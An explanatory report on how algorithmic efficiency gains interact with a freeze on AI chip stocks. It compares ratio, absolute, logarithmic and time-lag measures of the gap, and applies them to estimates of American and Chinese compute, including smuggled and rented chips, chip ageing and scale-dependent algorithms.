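# Absolute and proportional gaps in AI compute when efficiency gains multiply unequal chip stocks

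## How efficiency gains multiply compute, and four ways to measure the gap

A compute freeze is an agreement between rivals, usually states, to stop the growth of the computing power they use for artificial intelligence. Under grandfathering, each party keeps what it held on the day the freeze began, so unequal holdings stay unequal. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, which a hardware freeze does not forbid. If one party has ten times as many chips as the other and both adopt the same better algorithms, the ratio stays at ten to one, but the difference in what their chips can do grows every year. Whether the gap appears stable or growing therefore depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference.

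### Compute, algorithms and their product

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Since chips differ, they often convert to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a collection of hardware. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Chip owners have to divide their chips between training and inference.

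Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A freeze would stop that kind of growth, whether the parties agree to cap the number of chips or the size of training runs.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image classifier, reached in 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The term "algorithmic" is a little loose, because most published estimates also include gains from better training data, which lowers the compute needed for a given result.

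Gains in hardware and gains in algorithms multiply, because a better algorithm makes every operation go further, including the operations that new chips add. Twice the chips at twice the efficiency do four times the work. Hernandez and Brown reckoned that the compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 while efficiency improved 25-fold, and took the product, 7.5 million, as the growth in effective compute. By this they meant the compute that a developer would have needed to get the 2018 results by simply scaling up the methods of 2012. They called the calculation speculative, but the definition has stuck. In symbols,

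E = A × C

where C is physical compute, A is the efficiency multiplier (how many times less compute the same result now needs, relative to a stated starting date) and E is effective compute. The same product works for running models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, multiplies a fixed stock of chips by its efficiency to get the amount of research work that AI systems can supply.

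A freeze holds C constant but does not limit A. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks down the annual growth in effective compute. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3, for a combined factor of roughly 11. Without better chips or extra spending, effective compute would still roughly triple every year.

### Ten against one

Suppose the larger holder has 10 units of compute and the smaller holder has 1 when the freeze begins, and A starts at 1 and triples each year for both.

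| Year | Efficiency multiplier | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Compute ratio | Absolute gap | Logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 81 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 27 | 10 | 243 | 2.30 |

The ratio stays constant because A multiplies both chip stocks and cancels when one is divided by the other. The absolute gap is A × (10 − 1), so it triples when A triples. By year 3, the gap is about 24 times the larger holder's initial compute.

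The logarithmic gap is the natural logarithm of the larger holder's effective compute minus that of the smaller. It equals ln 10 and adds no information to the ratio, but it is useful because measured capability seems to rise by equal steps each time compute multiplies by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale, built from 38 benchmarks, and treated capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. On the paper's average slope, a tenfold advantage in training compute corresponds to about 0.39 points, close to the difference between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. That slope is based on only twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama, and it differed between generations, so the 0.39 could as well be 0.28 or 0.46. If the relationship is linear,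 the larger holder's lead in capability is the same in year 3 as in year 0, although its lead in effective compute has grown from 9 units to 243.

A fourth measure puts the gap in years. Pick a threshold T, meaning an amount of effective compute at which something new becomes possible, and ask how long after the larger holder the smaller one gets there. Write g for the annual multiplier, so that A = gᵗ after t years. The larger holder, with stock C₁, crosses the threshold when gᵗ × C₁ = T, that is, at

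t₁ = ln(T / C₁) / ln g

and the smaller holder, with stock C₂, at t₂ = ln(T / C₂) / ln g. Subtract one from the other and T disappears:

time lag = ln(C₁ / C₂) / ln g

With a ratio of 10 and a multiplier of 3, the lag is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099, or 2.1 years. If A grew ninefold a year, the lag would be half that, because ln 9 is twice ln 3.

The smaller holder reaches any threshold the same length of time after the larger one. It always has a tenfold shortfall to make up, and can do so only through growth in A. At a steady growth rate, A takes as long to go from 1 to 10 as from 1,000 to 10,000. The larger holder passes a threshold of 90 at 2 years and the smaller one at 4.1 years. For a threshold ten thousand times higher, the times are 10.4 and 12.5 years. The larger holder's absolute lead when the smaller one arrives does grow with the threshold. When the smaller holder reaches 90,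 for example, the larger one has 900.

The lag is the same for every threshold only if the threshold is at least 10 and A grows steadily. The larger holder passed any threshold below 10 before the freeze began, so the smaller holder's remaining wait is shorter. For a threshold of 5, it is a year and a half. In general, the lag is the time A takes to grow tenfold after the larger holder crosses the threshold. If algorithmic progress slows, the lag is longer for higher thresholds, and if progress stops before A has grown tenfold again, the smaller holder never reaches the threshold.

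### How fast the multiplier grows

The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. Estimates usually start from historical data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. It starts with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the amount of text D it trains on, and lets the effective values of N and D grow exponentially over time. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The paper estimates that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved roughly every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency rose about threefold a year. This estimate covers only pre-training,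 the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later tuning, which has produced much of the recent improvement, including in reasoning models.

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They estimated how much capability rises with compute within one Llama generation, where the training recipe stays the same, and attributed any further gains in later frontier models to better algorithms and data. Estimates across the three generations ranged from 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 means no progress. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they compared only the models with the best algorithms at the time.

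The highest well-known estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of a series of capability levels, fitted a line to the successive records for the least training compute needed to reach it. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell 60-fold. The individual lines varied widely, with one falling 30,000-fold a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

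Models have also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only open models to exclude the effects of competition. Anson Ho, lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 training estimates, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He called the evidence shoddy, and his best guess was a tenfold gain a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

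| Estimate | What it measures | Annual multiplier | Time lag at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for a fixed accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability score, frontier models | about 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least training compute for a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months |
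| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Cost of running a model of fixed quality, hardware prices removed | about 3 | 2.1 years |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal judgement, all training | about 10 (2 to 50) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |

The estimates vary partly because of noise and partly because they measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress concerns capabilities that nobody has reached before, and it is measured by how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match the best new model. Hardly anyone spends the money to scale up obsolete methods that far, so researchers have to infer the amount from scaling laws.

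A follower has advantages over a leader because it knows that a capability can be achieved, and sometimes how. It can also train on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation cannot take anyone past the frontier, since it needs a teacher. Catch-up figures are also inflated when the first developer to reach a capability level used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of Scher's levels, with a very large training run. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with what looks like far less compute, but the field is very unlikely to have become ten times more efficient in that week. Frontier progress may still be fast, because Hernandez and Brown suspected that the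 largest gains come before a capability first appears, when no one can observe them. For example, scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times the compute or more.

Under a freeze, the frontier rate determines when the larger holder reaches a new threshold, and the catch-up rate determines how long the smaller holder takes to follow. Suppose the larger holder has ten times as many chips. If the frontier rate is 3x a year and the catch-up rate is 16x, the smaller holder is ten months behind, rather than the twenty-five months it would be if both rates were 3x. Ten months of progress at 3x a year is a factor of about 2.5, so the ratio of effective compute is 2.5 to 1, although the chip ratio is still 10 to 1. A smaller holder that can distil from its rival's models has, in effect, a better multiplier than its rival,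 but the larger holder may be able to cut off access to those models.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog essay whose author admits to having no experience training such models, argues for a much lower figure. It treats the agreement of several estimates around 3 or 4 as a coincidence, because they measure different kinds of things. It estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 total less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. This excludes the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which current language models are based. It attributes the remaining gains to better data, distillation, and tuning to particular hardware, which has a ceiling. At 30 per cent a year, a holder with a tenth of the compute would lag by almost nine years. That is probably too pessimistic for the smaller holder, because a freeze on chips does not stop anyone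 from improving data. Still, the more reassuring two-year lag depends heavily on the threefold figure.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The example gives both holders the same A, but real developers have different values of A. Ho concedes in the Epoch AI newsletter that his 2024 estimate, which modelled efficiency as a function of the date alone, assumed that laboratories were uniform, which is "clearly false". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, and differences between developers. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last parts of that period, or by somewhat more than three a year. The differences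 between developers were larger. Compared with a baseline of small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

A 60-fold efficiency advantage would more than offset a 10-to-1 disadvantage in chips. But it occurs among smaller models, some of which are trained on text that bigger models wrote, and the usual accounting leaves out the bigger models' compute. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance to training compute. Assuming equal efficiency multipliers is therefore a fair approximation for two rivals who both train at the frontier, but a poor one for a chip holder that specialises in small models.

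A delay in adopting the same algorithms is easier to handle, because it adds to the lag. If the smaller holder gets every improvement a year late, its A is always a third of its rival's. The effective ratio is then 30 to 1, and the lag is 3.1 years.

The example also holds chip stocks fixed, which assumes honest counting and compliance. Real chip counts are uncertain even when nobody cheats. Even with a fixed stock, a developer can double the size of a training run by running the chips for twice as long. Past values of g may also not hold during a freeze. They were estimated from years in which compute was growing several times over, and some algorithmic improvements may help only in larger training runs. In the extreme case modelled in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability stalls once compute stops growing.

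Last, the example assumes that effective compute is what matters. A single number for each holder doesn't show how that holder uses its chips. A larger holder that trains with one unit and runs models on the other nine can't do a bigger training run than a smaller holder that trains with everything it has. A also doesn't capture every algorithmic advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that some advances make qualitatively new capabilities possible. No amount of compute under the old methods would be equivalent to those advances.

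The importance of any gap also depends on how much compute a given capability requires. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, projects the consequences of efficiency gains estimated at 3 to 60 times a year. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, regulators have to keep lowering the size of training run they permit, until perhaps a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train one. Long before that, both holders in the example would have enough compute to train the model, and the larger holder's extra units, however many there were, would not affect who could build it.

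## A freeze on today's American and Chinese chip stocks

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American firms owned over 70 per cent of this total, or at least 14 million: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Mainland Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, or a little more than a million.

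The ratio is therefore about 13 to 1. This is probably too high, because the Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have met part of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled stock at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can count these chips directly, so Epoch AI uses two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowers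 the total to allow for allegations that may prove false, then scales it up on the guess that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

The two results are close, but the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, and Epoch AI chose its central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Together with the roughly 1.2 million chips that China bought legally or made itself, the smuggled chips bring the total to nearly 2 million, a third of it smuggled. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million.

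Rented chips are even harder to count. In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to count China's chips from every source. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal imports, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and just over a million rented in foreign data centres, for a total of 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The domestic figure includes about 200,000 from smaller Chinese chip designers, whose output Epoch AI does not track. The article calls the rented figure "the mother of all uncertainties" because it depends heavily on one cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia and on a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

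A companion article from ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. The match is less impressive than it sounds because the result depends heavily on an assumed share of chips in use. The article estimated a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents and divided that by the share of the Chinese fleet working at any moment, which it assumed was 20 per cent. It considered 10 to 30 per cent plausible, a range that would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

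### How the counting rule moves the ratio

An inspector would find it easier to count the chips inside a country's borders, whoever owns them, than to count chips by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. Customs records may also reveal some of the smuggling. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China.

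An earlier count by location, based on Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters, put about 75 per cent of compute in the United States and 15 per cent in China in May 2025, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in such data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it. According to the customs figures, 18 per cent of the world's compute is in third countries, where either side can rent it.

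If the rented chips count as Chinese, they should also be subtracted from the American total, since American firms such as Oracle own many of them. Moving all of them gives the United States about 13 million and China about 2.8 million, a ratio of a little under 5 to 1. The United States is now trying to reverse that transfer. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule, the ratio of American to Chinese usable compute will rise even if the total number of chips stays the same.

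National totals also do not show how many chips one developer can use for one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. That ratio of 5 or 10 to 1 may overstate the gap between the largest developers, because DeepSeek is small beside ByteDance or Alibaba. Individual data centres differ more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

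The AI Futures Project also considered what would happen if China's government pooled two-thirds of the country's 2 million chips in a single national project while American companies kept competing with one another. That project would have 1.3 million chips, compared with OpenAI's 1.74 million. China would still be behind by seven to one in total, but its largest project would be behind by only 1.3 to 1. A freeze on national totals would not prevent this, or stop the Americans from pooling their own chips in response, which would restore the seven-to-one ratio.

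The table gives the ratio under each rule, and the time lag if efficiency triples every year.

| What counts | American side | Chinese side | Compute ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, without smuggled ones | 14 million | just over 1 million | 13 | 2.3 years |
| Chips owned, with smuggled ones | 14 million | 2 million (1.5 to 2.8) | 7 (5 to 9) | 1.8 years |
| Chips in the country | 72% of world supply | about 10% | 7 | 1.8 years |
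| Chips owned or rented | 13 million | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8) | 5 (3 to 7) | 1.4 years |
| One large site each | 1.2 million | 81,000 | 14 | 2.4 years |
| OpenAI against a pooled Chinese project | 1.74 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 | 3 months |

The pooled figure overstates China's position, because a national total combines chips of different makes and ages at many sites, and most of them could not work together on one training run. Compute suitable for training the best models is scarcer in China than compute in general. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian-language account of its study from October 2026.

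The H100-equivalent adds some error. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the unit compares chips by their theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations and leaves out memory and software. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with the export rules. They count for only 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. Measuring a freeze in this unit would therefore understate what China can do with its chips.

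### Seven to one under a freeze

The central estimates here are 14 million for the American stock and 2 million for the Chinese, because the ownership count with smuggled chips and the customs count both give a ratio near seven to one. The table assumes that a freeze began at the end of 2025 and that both sides' efficiency then tripled every year. It gives effective compute in millions of start-date equivalents, where one equivalent is the work one H100 could do with the algorithms available when the freeze began.

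| Year | American holder | Chinese holder | Compute ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 | 42 | 6 | 7 | 36 |
| 2 | 126 | 18 | 7 | 108 |
| 3 | 378 | 54 | 7 | 324 |

After three years, the gap in effective compute is 16 times the entire world stock at the start. Yet China by then has almost four times the effective compute that the United States had when the freeze began, having passed that level after ln 7 / ln 3, or 1.8 years. This lag would be ten months if efficiency grew tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess for all training, and a little over eight months if it grew sixteenfold, the lower of MIRI's catch-up rates.

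Uncertainty about the Chinese stock affects the ratio and the lag much more than the absolute gap. If China had 1.5 million rather than 2.8 million, the ratio would be 9 instead of 5 and the lag 2 years instead of 1.5. The absolute gap would be only about 12% larger, at 12.5 million instead of 11.2 million at the start and 337 million instead of 302 million in year 3, because it depends mostly on the American stock. American chips are easier to count, since their owners are mostly listed companies that buy from other listed companies. The ratio and the lag also depend heavily on how many chips smugglers got into China.

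### The same three years without a freeze

In reality, the world's stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast similar growth for 2026. Growth has been a little slower than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

Most of the new chips went to American firms. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, while China's share fell. Customs data show the same trend. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures, puts the US share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

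Smuggling offset some of this. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, a threefold rise that kept pace with world supply. Counts that exclude those chips therefore exaggerate how fast the ratio was growing. At 2.6-fold growth, the world stock would have reached about 40 million by October 2026, when the Institute for Progress put the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, at 4.6 million. If American firms still owned about 70 per cent of the world's chips, the ratio on this widest count was about 6 to 1, up from about 5 to 1 at the end of 2025. The errors in these estimates are large, so the rise is only weak evidence that the ratio changed.

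The outlook for China's own chip production is a stronger reason to expect the ratio to widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also projects that the Horinger site will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and finds that the compute at the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. Even with Horinger's growth, two more doublings would turn a ratio of 14 to 1 into more than 30 to 1.

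The Institute for Progress forecast that China's total would grow 1.9-fold, from 4.6 million to 8.8 million in 2027. That forecast predates the new American rule and includes 2.8 million that was rented. Suppose nevertheless that China's chips grow 1.9-fold a year from 2 million, America's grow 2.6-fold a year from 14 million, and efficiency triples for both as before.

| Year | Ratio with a freeze | Ratio without | Gap with a freeze (millions) | Gap without (millions) |
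|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 36 | 98 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 108 | 787 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 | 324 | 6,273 |

The freeze stops the ratio from growing and slows the growth of the absolute gap, though the gap still grows 27-fold. By both measures, China does better with the freeze than without it, and better with an early freeze than a late one, because each year of delay would fix the ratio at a level worse for China.

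Measured in years, though, the freeze is worse for China at first. Without it, China's chip stock grows 1.9-fold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, so its effective compute grows 5.7-fold a year. At that rate, China takes 1.1 years to grow sevenfold and reach America's starting level. Under a freeze, only algorithms improve, and the lag is 1.8 years. Without a freeze, the lag lengthens because America's effective compute grows faster, at 7.8-fold a year, but it stays below 1.8 years for more than three and a half years. A Chinese government that expected the decisive advances within three years, and cared mainly about how soon it would have them, could reasonably refuse a freeze that improved its position on every other measure. The freeze would also delay the advances in America, which may be the purpose of the agreement.

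These growth rates depend on policy, and a change in export rules could move the ratio either way. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would raise the central estimate for China from 2 million to 5 million, a larger increase than smuggling could plausibly produce.

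### How a frozen stock ages

The compute in use would keep growing for a while after a freeze on sales, because new chips take months to install. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If owners could install the rest, the compute in use would rise by a quarter to two-thirds. An agreement that counted only running chips would prevent this, but the side with more uninstalled chips would lose the most.

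Epoch AI's totals do not subtract chips that fail or are retired. This matters little while the stock is growing so fast that the last two years' sales make up most of it, but it would matter a great deal under a freeze. According to the Institute for Progress, earlier generations of chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. Suppose each side loses a quarter of its remaining chips every year and is not allowed to replace them. Effective compute then grows 2.25-fold a year (3 × 0.75). The ratio stays at 7, the lag rises to 2.4 years, and the gap reaches 137 million in year 3 instead of 324 million. A quarter a year is probably too pessimistic, because owners often retire chips when better ones come out, and they would have good reason to keep old ones running if they could not replace them.

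The two stocks may also wear out at different rates. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can repair them. If China lost 20 per cent of its chips each year and America lost 10 per cent, an American lead of 7 to 1 would grow to about 10 to 1 in three years, even if both sides kept to the agreement.

Negotiators would therefore probably want to allow replacement, and how much the stock could grow would depend on the unit they count in. The crudest rule is one new chip for one old chip. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100. Huawei's 910C, the better of its two main AI chips, performs about three-quarters as many as an H100. An American owner who swapped every H100 for a B200 would multiply its compute by 2.5, while a Chinese owner who had to buy from Huawei would lose a quarter. If both sides replaced everything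 that way, a ratio of 7 between American and Chinese compute would become 23 with the same number of chips on each side.

A cap on replacement spending would still let compute grow, but more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would buy 3.3 times as much performance after three years.

A cap on H100-equivalents closes both loopholes for arithmetic but leaves one open for inference. Epoch AI's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve when models work as agents on long tasks, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw operations. On that index, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s, and the next generation will be about 2.2 times as capable again, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language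 news report on the index. The world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while its peak operations grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could serve about three-quarters more requests than a year before. These figures describe what hardware could do in theory, and when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. Still, a party that replaced old chips with new ones under such a cap could run many more AI systems at once without raising its official total.

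An equal right to replace chips also means little to a side that cannot make enough of them. If a fifth of each stock failed every year, America would need 2.8 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year and China 400,000. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. On ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's two main chips added about 700,000 between the start of 2024 and the spring of 2026, or a little over 300,000 a year. Other Chinese chip makers could perhaps cover the shortfall, but most of China's production would have to go to replacing failed chips.

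## Do larger training runs gain more from the same algorithms?

The tables so far apply the same efficiency multiplier to both holders, whatever the size of their training runs. An algorithm that saves a larger share of the compute in a large run than in a small one would break that assumption. The holder with more chips would get a larger multiplier from the same discovery, and its effective lead could widen during a freeze even if both sides shared everything they learned.

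Most estimates of the multiplier come from records of published models, which differ in size, date and recipe all at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead trained old and new designs side by side to find the sources of the gains that Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024. The 2024 estimate implies that a language model needed 22,000 times less compute to reach a given accuracy in 2023 than in 2012.

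### Old and new designs side by side

The first experiments were ablations. The researchers took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

Most changes raised efficiency by less than a factor of 2. A newer activation function, which sets how an artificial neuron responds to its input, gave a factor of 1.17. Rotary encoding, a way to represent the position of each word, gave 1.44. Normalising the signal before each processing step rather than after gave 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

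In the second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the training run for three designs: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to an early form. LSTMs read text one word at a time and dominated language modelling before 2017. None of the three designs had more than 29 million parameters. Because text is partly unpredictable, loss has a floor, which the researchers put at 1.9. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the gap between loss and this floor by about 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the modern Transformer.

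The two curves therefore move apart as compute increases. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. The advantage is about 77-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. The retro Transformer improved almost as fast with compute as the modern one (18.5 per cent per tenfold increase), so the later refinements gave roughly the same multiplier at every size tested.

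The other large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, and it required no new design. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule in 2020, and a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer would train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much text.

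The two rules give about equally good results at around 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a small developer who kept using Kaplan's rule lost almost nothing. Beyond that scale, Kaplan's rule wastes more and more compute on model size. According to a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, switching away from it gives a 1.2-fold compute saving for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 7-fold at 10²³ and 46-fold at 10²⁵.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic changes since 2012 made the largest training runs of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 3,360 times more efficient. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared by their logarithms. Measured this way, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total.

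### What a steeper curve does to a ten-to-one ratio

Gundlach and colleagues describe a gain by a function f rather than a single number. If a model trained with the old algorithm on compute C performs as well as one trained with the new algorithm on C / f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. A constant f is the case assumed so far. Suppose instead that the gain grows as a power of compute:

f(C) = k × C^s

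A holder now trains with the new algorithm on physical compute P. Its effective compute E, in old-algorithm units, is the amount the old algorithm would have needed to match it, so E / f(E) = P. Substituting for f gives

E = (k × P)^(1 / (1 − s))

When the larger holder's E is divided by the smaller holder's, k cancels and a physical ratio R becomes

R^(1 / (1 − s))

With R = 10 and s = 0.1, the ratio of effective compute is 10 to the power 1.11, or 12.9. The same algorithm gives the larger holder a multiplier 1.29 times its rival's.

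We can calculate s for past changes from the fitted curves. When the old and new designs both follow power laws, s is 1 minus the ratio of the old exponent to the new one. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so s was 0.28 for that change. For the Chinchilla correction, s approaches 0.51 in very large runs.

| Change of algorithm | s | Ratio of 10 becomes | Ratio of 7 becomes |
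|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain at every scale | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Retro to modern Transformer | 0.04 | 11 | 7.6 |
| Illustration | 0.1 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 0.28 | 24 | 15 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla, very large runs | 0.51 | 108 | 52 |

Several modest changes in a row would have the same effect as one big one. Three successive algorithms, each with an s of 0.1 relative to the one before, would raise R from 10 to 23.5. R is the ratio between training runs, which may be much smaller than the ratio between national chip stocks. If China pooled its chips and the ratio between its training run and OpenAI's were 1.3 to 1, even a change as large as the arrival of the Transformer would raise R only to 1.4.

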